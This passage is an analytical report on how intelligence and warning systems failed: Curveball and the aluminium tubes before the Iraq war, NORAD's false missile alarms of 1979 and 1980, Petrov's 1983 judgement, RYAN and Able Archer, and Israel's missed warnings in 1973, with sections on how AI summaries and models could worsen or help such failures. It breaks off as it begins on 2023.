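The biological judgement depended largely on one man. An Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants. That service questioned him and passed his accounts to the Pentagon's Defense HUMINT Service, which collects intelligence from human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT sent almost 100 reports from him to the other agencies. The wording of US assessments became steadily firmer:

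| Date | Assessment | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | Special report by the agencies | "credible reporting from a single source suggests" production, which they "cannot confirm" |
| October 2001 | CIA paper | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| September 2002 | CIA director's Senate testimony | "we know" that Iraq has developed mobile production |
| October 2002 | NIE | "high confidence" that Iraq "has" biological weapons |

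Three other people had described mobile plants, but each gave only one report. Defense HUMINT had already declared one of them a fabricator, and another withdrew his account after the war.

Some words changed their meaning as they passed from analysts to readers. The NIE described Curveball as "credible", apparently only in the sense that his descriptions were technically plausible. A lay reader would have assumed that the agencies trusted him.

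Doubts about Curveball also became milder as they rose through the CIA. According to a CIA division chief, an officer of the foreign service told him in autumn 2002 that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. In December, one of the division chief's subordinates wrote to senior colleagues that Curveball had possibly been "embellishing, a bit". After a heated meeting, an aide to the CIA's deputy director wrote in a draft summary that the agencies had judged Curveball credible after "an exhaustive review", and mentioned only further down that "legitimate questions" remained.

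The Secretary of State, Colin Powell, heard none of this before he used Curveball's claims at the United Nations in February 2003. The division chief said he had warned the deputy director, John McLaughlin, and the director, George Tenet. McLaughlin did not remember any such meeting, and Tenet said they had not discussed Curveball. The Commission could not determine exactly how far the warning was passed on.

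Short formats leave out doubts even when everyone is careful. The President's Daily Brief consisted of short articles with attention-grabbing headlines, which left little room for qualifications. The Commission added that a series of articles on one topic gave an impression of growing confirmation, even when they all relied on the same source.

### One source in several places

The NIE attributed its judgement about mobile plants to multiple sources, although Curveball had supplied nearly all the reports. The aide's summary also cited the agreement of several foreign services, at least one of which was itself receiving Curveball's accounts. This circular reporting inflates the odds just as counting one report three times did.

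The circular confirmation continued after the invasion. When US-led forces found two suspicious trailers in 2003, officials showed photographs of them to Curveball, who identified parts similar to those he had described. His answer could not confirm his story, because he would have had the same reason to recognise the parts if he had invented the plants. The Iraq Survey Group later found that the trailers almost certainly produced hydrogen.

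A false report can also come back into use after an organisation has rejected it. Defense HUMINT issued its notice about the fabricator in May 2002, but it did not recall his report on mobile plants or attach the notice to it electronically, so analysts had to remember the notice and recognise which reports were his. By July they were using his report again, and it reached the NIE and Powell's speech. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended meetings to check the speech but did not realise one of its claims came from the fabricator.

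Secrecy made such mistakes harder to notice. Agencies divide sensitive information into compartments, so that people see only what their work requires. One Iraqi source reported on chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. This should have aroused suspicion, because Iraq kept its programmes strictly separate. But each analyst saw only the reports on their own subject, so nobody noticed how much the source claimed to know. The CIA division chief thought the warning about Curveball was "no big deal" because he assumed that other sources supported the same judgement. He learned that they did not only shortly before Powell's speech.

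### Checks that nobody made

Each office that handled Curveball's reports relied on another to check whether he had seen what he described. Defense HUMINT considered itself merely a "conduit" for the reports and left it to analysts to decide whether to believe him. Analysts could judge whether a mobile plant would work, but they could not establish from their desks whether he had ever seen one. After the war, investigators checked his travel records and found that he had been outside Iraq at the time of a fatal plant accident he claimed to have witnessed.

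In the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes, different agencies were responsible for different technical subjects. US intelligence agencies learned in 2001 that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength tubes. The CIA believed they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, while the Department of Energy thought they were more likely for 81-millimetre rockets. The CIA became more confident when the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which had the government's experts on conventional weapons, judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets.

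But the centre's two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the dimensions of Iraq's existing 81-millimetre rockets, which the tubes matched exactly, including in wall thickness. The Department of Energy had published those dimensions in August 2001, in an assessment the analysts said they never received. The CIA had relied on an expert check in which nobody had made the most obvious comparison, between the tubes and Iraq's own rockets.

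Iraq had probably copied its rocket from an Italian model, and a CIA officer suggested obtaining the Italian specifications to check whether the tubes matched. The agency refused in September 2002 because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. The NIE even cited a price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign that Iraq gave the purchase high priority, although an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for similar tubes made to looser tolerances.

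When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, CIA analysts called this a cover story and counted it as support for their theory. Iraq would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, so the claim was weak evidence either way. By treating it as a sign of guilt, the analysts made their theory almost impossible to disprove.

Blame is hard to assign when many people each did part of the work. The CIA analyst Jack Davis offered a rule in an essay reprinted by Bruce (2016) in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*. He would blame analysts who neglect a sound method in regular use, managers who let other priorities displace such methods, and leaders who set them aside for political reasons. If no available method would have given the right answer, he would blame "history". Under this rule, analysts were at fault for not comparing the rocket dimensions, and managers were mainly to blame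 for the failure to recall a known fabricator's report.

### Rewards and small deviations

People respond to what their employer rewards. The Commission found that the CIA and Defense HUMINT judged the officers who recruit sources largely by how many they recruited. An officer who spent two years recruiting one well-placed official could therefore look less productive than one who signed up several people who knew little. The deadline for the NIE may also have cut short its normal review.

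Agencies can also benefit from agreeing with the majority. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes, the main evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, yet it joined the majority in concluding that the programme had revived. It relied partly on reports of uranium purchases in Africa. The other agencies gave these reports little weight, and they later proved to rest on forged documents. The department's representative denied any political pressure but told the Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq wasn't rebuilding. Readers of the NIE saw that all but one of the agencies agreed on the conclusion.

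Standards can also slip gradually, without any decision to lower them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up in 1986. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers first found such damage in 1981, analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. The shuttles kept returning safely, so damage that had once been a warning became an expected result. Vaughan argued that the people involved were mostly following their organisation's rules and did not think they were being reckless.

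The treatment of Curveball followed a similar course. In 2000, an American who met him reported that he appeared to have a hangover. By early 2001, the foreign service was describing him as "out of control" and could not find him. Satellite images from that year showed a wall across the route that his mobile plants supposedly used. Analysts suggested that the wall might be a temporary structure meant to deceive them. Each problem had a possible explanation, but accepting one explanation made it easier to accept the next. NASA had been reassured by safe flights, although they were misleading. The Iraq analysts had no comparable test, and when inspectors searched and found nothing, the analysts only became persuaded that the plants were well hidden.

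### Political pressure or honest error?

The mechanisms above can operate without dishonesty, but critics have argued that political pressure also shaped the Iraq assessment. Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) notes a sharp change between earlier assessments and the NIE, which "suggests, but does not prove" that policymakers had begun to influence the agencies unduly. The Commission found no evidence of such pressure, and every analyst it asked denied changing a judgement because of it. The Senate committee also blamed failures in analysis. Its nine Republican and eight Democratic members approved the report unanimously, according to Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*.

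The timing supports the view that the agencies' error about biological weapons was honest. They raised their estimate of the threat in 2000, before George W. Bush took office. The CIA also dropped an alarming claim just before the invasion. The NIE had suggested that Iraq might use drones against the United States, because Iraq had tried to buy American mapping software. By early March 2003, the CIA was telling policymakers that it was an open question whether the attempt showed that intention.

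Analysts' denials are weaker evidence, because someone who has learned which conclusions are welcome may adapt to them without being told to, as the Department of Energy's position suggests. The Commission also had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the assessments, according to its own statement, quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. Colby and Baker (2014) recount that some people had wanted Congress to set up the Commission instead, with the power to compel testimony. Carnegie Endowment (2005) therefore objected that nobody could tell whether the agencies needed more pushing from the White House or had already received too much.

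Policymakers can also exaggerate an assessment after they receive it. Senator John Rockefeller, the Senate committee's vice-chairman in 2004, said in the Congressional Record that the committee had eventually concluded that the administration repeatedly presented intelligence as fact when it was unsubstantiated, contradicted or even nonexistent. The analysts could still have made honest mistakes. What happened inside the agencies adequately explains most of the errors in the NIE, but the public certainty about Iraq also came from policymakers.

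### What AI changes

AI could strengthen each of these mechanisms, although the evidence comes mostly from outside intelligence agencies. Most obviously, fluent prose could hide weak evidence. A person who knows little about a subject often writes a thin or hesitant draft, which alerts the reviewer, but a language model can write as fluently from one doubtful report as from 20 good ones.

The risk from summaries is easier to measure. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee published a study of ten language models' summaries of scientific texts, nearly 5,000 in all. These were almost five times as likely as human summaries to contain broad generalisations, and asking the models for accuracy did not reliably prevent this. Newer models may do better, and scientific papers differ from intelligence reports, but turning "a single source suggests" into "Iraq has" is the same kind of change. An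 agency may summarise a report for a desk, summarise the desk's paper for a daily brief, and then summarise the brief for a minister. A model at the third stage cannot restore a caveat dropped at the first unless it can consult the original report.

A late correction is less useful when reports circulate faster. The fabricator's report was back in use within two months, at a time when people had to find it and copy it into new papers by hand. Software that updates dozens of briefings every hour could copy such a report into all of them before anyone issued a recall.

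When several desks use the same model, two analysts who are not allowed to see each other's sources could both receive the same mistaken translation or summary. Compartments hide this common cause of error, and a senior reader could detect the overlap only if each paper named the model and version used.

Responsibility also becomes easier to pass on. The analyst can say that the agency approved the model, and the technical staff can say that the analyst was supposed to check its output. Standards may then slip, as they did with the shuttle's seals. An office might require analysts to compare every AI summary with the original, find few errors in the first month and reduce the checks to one in five. If nothing goes visibly wrong, one in 20 may soon seem enough, even though nobody has tested the model on the rare reports that matter most.

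### Keeping the doubt attached

US analytic standards already address much of what went wrong over Iraq. Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in its present form in 2015, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. They must also explain their uncertainty, consider alternatives and distinguish evidence from assumptions. The directive defines probability terms as numerical ranges, so "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%.

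A standard vocabulary does not correct a probability that leaves out an important doubt. The model's score of 0.87 for the rail yard fits "very likely" if the analyst reads it as a probability. But the score was valid only if the database entry was current. Suppose there was a 40% chance that the entry was out of date, and that the score would then have been 0.10. The overall probability would be about 56% (0.6 × 0.87 + 0.4 × 0.10), which barely qualifies as "likely".

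In the UK, the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals agency GCHQ commissioned a study of this problem from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. The 2024 report, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, found that AI was valuable to analysts but could worsen bias and uncertainty, and that its limitations could be hard to communicate. It recommended standard terms for AI-related uncertainty, training for analysts and decision-makers, and formal accreditation of AI systems. It also proposed keeping assessments readable for non-specialists, with further technical detail available on request.

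That last proposal has a weakness, because a busy minister may never request the detail. A limitation that could change the decision should appear beside the judgement. Accreditation has a similar weakness if analysts treat it as a reason to stop checking individual outputs.

Software could plausibly preserve sources and doubts better than people do. The Commission complained in 2005 that the agencies had no electronic means of tracking which sources supported a finished paper or briefing. Such a system could have shown that about 100 of the reports on mobile plants came from one man. It could also have marked every paragraph that used the fabricator's report as soon as Defense HUMINT issued its notice. People relying on memory had failed to do this, even with a knowledgeable official in the room.

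Much of this requires only a well-kept database. Language models could help by searching old papers for claims that lack a source, or by comparing a summary with its original and listing any caveats the summary left out. They would make mistakes, but a missed caveat does little harm if the link to the original remains. But no system could have preserved the warning the foreign officer gave over lunch unless the division chief had written it down in full and attached it to Curveball's reports.

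## How have systems for warning of nuclear attack raised false alarms, and what stopped them?

Officials had months to check the claims about Iraq. A warning of nuclear attack allowed only minutes, because a missile from the Soviet Union would have reached the United States in about half an hour, and one from a nearby submarine could have arrived sooner. That was too little time to trace a report back to its source, so the United States sent its commanders signals from different kinds of sensors, partly over separate lines, that they could compare immediately. By comparing them, commanders identified several false alarms in 1979 and 1980, some of which had begun in the system's own safety routines.

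### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command, assessed warnings at a command post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. In an attack, infrared satellites would first detect the heat of the missiles' rocket motors, and ground radars would then detect the missiles in flight (Hart and Goldwater, 1980, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*).

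Satellites and radars rely on different physical effects, so different things cause false alarms in each. A heat source on the ground may look like a rocket to a satellite but will not produce the radar echo of a missile. In 1960, a radar in Greenland reported an attack after picking up echoes from the Moon, but the Moon would not have looked like a rocket motor to a satellite. Suppose the satellites falsely show an attack on one day in 100 and the radars on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will show a false attack on the same day about once in 274 years.

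Requiring both signals can leave a real attack unconfirmed or delay its confirmation. If each kind of sensor independently detects 95% of attacks, nearly 10% of attacks will escape at least one of them. The radars also detect a missile launched from Soviet territory several minutes later than the satellites do.

Two sensors don't provide independent warnings if their signals pass through the same faulty computer. NORAD analysed the sensor data and sent its results to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and to command centres at the Pentagon and a backup site. The satellites and the newer radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all these posts, so an officer at SAC could check NORAD's results against it.

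Staff had plenty of practice evaluating possible threats to North America. According to Hart and Goldwater, the command posts held 147 conferences for this purpose between January 1979 and June 1980, about two a week. Only four alarms in that period led to a threat assessment conference, the next level up, which brought in more senior officers. The highest-level conference, which would have included the president, had never met.

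### Exercise data on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack because a simulated attack, meant for testing, had entered the live warning system. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) reports that the duty staff could not tell at once that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a real one. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed contradictions within a minute. A threat assessment conference judged the alarm false less than six minutes after it began.

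Ten fighters took off during the alarm, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls that account a distortion. Test software had somehow moved into the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

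Brown told Carter that the system corrected errors before they could "cascade in a dangerous way". But according to the National Security Archive's later summary of the records, eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. That is hard to reconcile with Brown's account, and he was defending his own department's system.

A famous story about that night may also be wrong. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that a phone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned the alarm was false. Notes by Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, released in 2020, raise doubts about whether this happened, and Brzezinski may have confused two alarms.

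### A faulty chip

At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC staff telephoned NORAD, where nobody could see any launches. SAC's duty controller still sent crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because he had instructions to do so at any sign of an attack. SAC's display cleared, then showed missiles launched from Soviet territory. Later, submarine-launched missiles appeared on the Pentagon's display.

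| | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD's own display | A mass attack | No attack |
| SAC, on the line from NORAD | The same mass attack | Submarine missiles, then nothing, then land-based missiles |
| Pentagon, on the line from NORAD | The same mass attack | Submarine missiles, later than at SAC |
| Satellites and radars | No launches | No launches |

The 1979 alarm was the more deceptive of the two. Engineers had designed the simulated attack to look real, and NORAD was sending it to every command post, so their agreement was not evidence of an attack. In June 1980, the posts received conflicting attack data, and the numbers changed in no sensible order. Hart and Goldwater report that staff gave both facts, and the lack of any signal from the sensors, as their reasons for rejecting the data within minutes.

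A faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled NORAD's messages caused the false alarm. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages, so its staff could not see the false warnings.

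The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling such a conference also triggered other procedures. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off and took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that nothing was wrong.

Three days later, NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack appeared again and SAC crews restarted their engines. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that staff contained this alarm without a threat assessment conference.

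GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors, attributed the false alarms to faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. NORAD changed the format of its line checks and added a display of what it was sending. It also built a separate test site for $16 million, so engineers no longer had to test software on the live system. SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data, under most conditions, with data received directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

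Real launches could also raise alarms. In March 1980, sensors correctly detected missiles that the Soviet Union had launched from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the possible paths of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference ended five minutes later, when officers established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. If the chip had failed during those minutes, the direct lines would have shown real launches while NORAD's line showed an attack.

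### Stanislav Petrov's judgement

The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow that received the satellite data, judged the alarm false. The usual explanation is that the system had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

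Most of the public evidence comes from what Petrov and his former commander, General Yury Votintsev, recalled in the 1990s. No Soviet duty log or investigation report appears to be public. Some retellings change an important detail. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, for example, Keating (2026) writes that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors, but Petrov told David Hoffman of The Washington Post in 1999 that he telephoned them and said the alarm was false. He had no authority to launch missiles, and people above him would have had to act on his report.

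Petrov said he judged the warning false because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing. He also admitted that he had not been sure.

The radars were less help than they seem, because by the time they could confirm an attack, Soviet leaders would have had little time left to decide. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, estimates that Soviet satellites could give about 30 minutes' warning of missiles launched from the United States, and the older early-warning radars about 13. Even in a real attack, those radars would have shown nothing for roughly the first 17 minutes after the satellites could detect it.

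A different officer might have passed the alarm on as real. Petrov later said that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. War would not have followed automatically, because senior commanders and political leaders would still have had to choose between launching and waiting to see whether radar confirmed the attack. But they would have made that choice after a duty officer had told them the attack was genuine.

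Tension was already high that month. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was falling seriously ill. A direct military confrontation would have made the alarm harder to dismiss. Petrov's argument about five missiles assumed that any US attack would be massive. An officer who feared a small strike on the country's leaders could have taken the five missiles for the start of one.

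The satellite system might have been more dangerous that night if it had had a better record. It had only recently achieved full coverage of the US missile fields, so Petrov had good reason to doubt it. An officer who had watched it work correctly for ten years would probably have been more prone to automation bias. Attacks are so rare that even a very good system's alarms would usually be false, but an officer who had seen no alarms for ten years would have had no practice at rejecting one.

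### How the KGB looked for signs of attack

Soviet intelligence also watched for a coming attack through a programme called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. It had two parts, a computer model and a worldwide search for warning signs. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed the model in the 1970s to compare Soviet and US strength. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reports that the model combined many thousands of weighted military, economic and political items into a score for Soviet strength, with US strength set at 100. The programme's experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984, the score had fallen to 45.

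The items were questionable choices. They reportedly reflected what the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War, when industrial strength mattered over several years. But a country with a weaker economy can still deter a nuclear attack if enough of its missiles would survive. The Board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers and it seemed to put a confusing situation into numbers.

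The KGB began looking for signs of a coming nuclear attack in 1981. In a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Andropov, who then headed the KGB, made it the service's main objective "not to miss" preparations for a nuclear strike. From February 1983, KGB offices in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had learned nothing new. Moscow asked officers to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses, and to look for blood drives and unusual movements of gold and paintings.

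The London office sent a report about a local blood-donor campaign, and Moscow praised it as especially interesting. A British newspaper story about a cruise-missile exercise reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". Neither was good evidence of an attack, because hospitals need blood and newspapers cover the armed forces every year. To judge such reports, Moscow needed to know how often the same signs appeared in peacetime.

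None of the London officers who reported on politics believed that an attack was close, and two of them complained to their chief. They still sent reports, which reached Moscow without clear sources or context. The Board called the result a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which leaders' fears led to more reports and the reports increased those fears.

The computer's influence is less certain. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, based any war plan on the model, and could not establish how much the model's scores affected the leaders' thinking. The best examples of the reporting cycle date from early 1984, so they are weak evidence of how the programme worked in the autumn of 1983.

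### How dangerous was Able Archer?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year's exercise tested new procedures and simulated raising NATO forces through every stage of alert. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes an unusually strong response from the Soviet Union and its allies. They flew more than 36 intelligence flights and suspended other flights for a week, probably to have more aircraft ready for combat. Some units moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the forces that would use them.

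The Board had little doubt that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought that a few badly timed coincidences could have made the situation extremely dangerous. It criticised two US intelligence estimates from 1984 for confidently concluding that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. Analysts had explained away evidence that did not fit. The Board also noted that the American officers in charge of the exercise, acting "out of instinct, not informed guidance", had not responded to the Soviet alert. This was the right decision, because raising their own alert could have confirmed Soviet fears.

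Sceptics answer that alarming language and local precautions do not show that war was close. A CIA analysis from December 1983, later published by the National Security Archive, concluded that Moscow was "playing up" the danger and did not expect a military confrontation soon. US intelligence saw no large-scale mobilisation, though the Board questioned whether it would have detected one. The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020, using archives from former Warsaw Pact countries, that RYAN was nowhere near operational in November 1983 and that the Pact's observers had watched the exercise calmly.

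The Board acknowledged that some of the unusual Soviet actions could have harmless explanations, but treated them together as a pattern. That can be sensible, but it is also a weakness in the Board's reasoning, since RYAN similarly treated many weak signs as one strong one. The evidence supports real anxiety in parts of the Soviet armed forces and intelligence services, but the case that leaders came close to ordering an attack is much weaker.

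The Board's main recommendation was that analysts set out each plausible explanation, how likely it was, and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. This recommendation does not depend on settling the dispute. Even if analysts had thought there was only a 10% chance that Soviet fears were genuine, that would have been a good reason to make the next exercise look less like preparation for war.

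### Do extra safeguards make accidents more likely?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, each event triggers the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Adding safeguards can make such a system more complex and so create new ways for it to fail.

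Scott Sagan, a political scientist, applied this argument to US nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He later described three ways backups can do harm. A backup may fail for the same reason as whatever it protects, people may do their own jobs less carefully because it exists, and organisations may take greater risks because they feel safer.

The NORAD alarms fit much of this argument. They began with a software test, a line check and a search for a fault, all meant to make the system more reliable. A conference called to end one alarm led to another aircraft taking off. The National Security Archive summarises Sagan's warning that the same false alarms could have been far more dangerous during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

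Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that ran dangerous technology with very few serious accidents. These high-reliability organisations trained constantly, encouraged staff to report mistakes, maintained backups, and let the people with the most relevant knowledge make urgent decisions, whatever their rank. La Porte and Rochlin replied to Perrow that they wanted to explain why these organisations had done so well, and had never claimed that such organisations could avoid accidents forever.

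That research also helps to explain what happened at NORAD. Officers who evaluated possible threats twice a week knew what a real attack should look like, and they compared the signals instead of trusting the first screen. NORAD also learned from its mistakes, since it launched fighters in November 1979 but not in June 1980. But the fixes dealt with known causes. Brown assured Carter that the 1979 incident could not recur, but seven months later a different fault caused another alarm. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of testimony from 1985, reports that false events were still occurring.

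The peaceful outcomes cannot settle the argument. If each of the four threat assessment conferences had carried a one-in-five chance of disaster, there would still have been a 41% chance that all four ended safely. The details of the alarms are more informative. The direct sensor lines helped because they bypassed the failed computer, while the line check did harm because it used the same message format as a real warning. A new safeguard is therefore more likely to help if its failure would not produce the signal it is supposed to check.

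### What AI could change

Governments disclose little about AI in nuclear warning. In 2024, General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, said that AI could improve decisions about nuclear forces but must never make them. The same year, the United States and China agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Public statements do not show whether any country already uses AI models to classify signals from missile-warning sensors, or how well the models would do it.

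A rule about the launch decision covers only the last step. Keating argues that people can make disastrous decisions with AI's help even when they keep full control. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told him that AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where its data came from. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went beyond the launch decision by committing the US to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. But having a person at each step gives little protection if they all read the same model's output.

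A model that combined satellite and radar data into one probability of attack might reject sunlight on clouds better than the Soviet system did in 1983. But commanders who saw only that probability could no longer notice when one kind of sensor had detected missiles and the other had not. They would also be unable to compare what NORAD was sending with what the sensors themselves reported, the comparison that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

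Training the model would also be difficult, because no country has recorded a large nuclear missile attack and engineers would have to rely partly on simulations. Such a model might well have rejected the random numbers of June 1980, but it could have given the simulated attack of November 1979 a very high score, because that simulation would have closely resembled its training examples.

AI could also affect how leaders interpret an alarm, even if the sensors and their software don't use it. A language model that summarised thousands of reports about an enemy's intentions could repeat RYAN's mistake much faster, especially if officials had told it to search only for signs of war. A president who had read such summaries for weeks would be more likely to believe a false alarm.

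Human control is also less useful when there is no time to exercise it. In the late 1970s, the US added an option to its war plans to launch missiles while an attack was still on its way. In a 1979 memorandum published by the National Security Archive, Odom objected that warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that US missiles were under attack. Faster analysis might give a president a few more minutes to question a warning. Those minutes would not help if commanders used them to set an earlier deadline, or if the president could not check the warning against the sensors directly.

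## How did Israel miss the attacks of 1973 and 2023?

Israeli intelligence twice failed to recognise that a real attack was coming, though it had far longer than the minutes available to the officers who faced NORAD's false alarms. On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces along the Suez Canal and on the Golan Heights. On 7 October 2023, Hamas, the armed Palestinian group that governed Gaza, led an attack across the border. Gunmen killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage, according to Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). Both times, Israeli intelligence had seen the preparations but explained them as something less dangerous.

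### The belief that Egypt was not ready

In 1973, Military Intelligence was the only body in Israel that assessed whether war was likely. The Agranat Commission (1974), a state inquiry led by the president of the Supreme Court, found that Military Intelligence analysts had held stubbornly to what they called "the conception". They believed that Egypt would not go to war until its air force could attack Israel's main airfields, and that Syria would attack only together with Egypt. A single mistake about Egypt could therefore lead them to miss an attack on both fronts.

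*The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), by the Israeli political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph, traces the conception to genuine Egyptian information and shows that President Anwar Sadat had stopped waiting for the aircraft by late 1972. Like the database entry for the rail yard, the belief had once been true, and analysts kept using it after it was out of date.

Israeli analysts could see the Egyptian and Syrian armies gathering in 1973. The Commission found that the deployments were unprecedented in size and in the way they faced the front, but analysts attributed them to an exercise in Egypt and defensive precautions in Syria. Evidence against this view did not always reach senior commanders. According to Israel National News, Major General Eli Zeira, the director of Military Intelligence, testified that a report of an Egyptian plan to cross the canal did not reach the chief of staff because it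 seemed illogical. Keinon, in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*, reports that an intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning of a Syrian attack.

The exercise was hard to rule out as an explanation because troops move to a canal for an exercise much as they do for an attack. Analysts needed evidence that an exercise would not produce. Shortly before the war, the Soviet Union, which armed both countries, evacuated Soviet families from Egypt and Syria. If, for illustration, such an evacuation would precede 40% of attacks but only 2% of exercises, it would raise a 5% chance of war to about 51%. The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission* describes a letter in which the Commission's chairman told Zeira he had failed to disclose this intelligence fully.

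### The fourth build-up

Egypt had massed troops along the canal in 1971, 1972 and May 1973 without attacking. Zeira told the Commission that an officer who studied such a build-up for the fourth time would take it "as data of a drill", according to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*. This is alarm fatigue, in which people become less willing to act on an alarm after several false ones. In the spring of 1973, the chief of staff, David Elazar, raised the army's readiness although Military Intelligence thought war unlikely. When no war came, the analysts seemed to have been right and the precautions seemed wasteful.

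It was reasonable to find the fourth build-up less alarming than the first. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a chance from a few cases, divides the number of wars plus one by the number of build-ups plus two. After three build-ups and no wars, it gives a one-in-five chance that the next build-up will lead to war. Yet on the day before the war, Military Intelligence described the probability as "low" and even "lower than low". The rule also assumes that the analyst started with no idea of the true rate and that the new case resembles the old ones. This build-up was larger than the earlier ones, so the three harmless cases were weaker evidence than they seemed.

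### Safeguards that depended on one another

Zeira had promised the army enough warning for an orderly call-up of its reserves. The Commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise, but the army had built its defence plans on it and had no detailed plan for its regular forces to hold both fronts without the reserves after a surprise attack. When Zeira finally gave a warning, at about 4.30 a.m. on the day of the attack, he said the war would start at 6 p.m., but it began at about 2 p.m.

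Elazar and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, may also have relied on a technical safeguard that was not working. In a 2013 article in *The Middle East Journal*, Bar-Joseph argued that Zeira did not fully activate secret listening devices in Egypt, known as the "special means of collection", until it was too late. He also argued that Zeira's superiors believed the devices were active and were reassured when they heard nothing alarming. That silence would have been some evidence of peace only if the devices had been working.

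In its published interim report, the Commission wrote that Zeira had shown "exaggerated caution" by not using additional measures that might have revealed important information. It did not name the devices or accuse him of misleading anyone about them, so the claim about what his superiors believed rests on later scholarship.

### Hamas's plan and the people who believed it

After an 11-day war in May 2021, Israel's military thought Hamas's heavy losses had deterred it from major action, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*. Hamas encouraged this belief by publicly seeking a ceasefire while it prepared to break through the border, as Ynetnews' *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* recounts.

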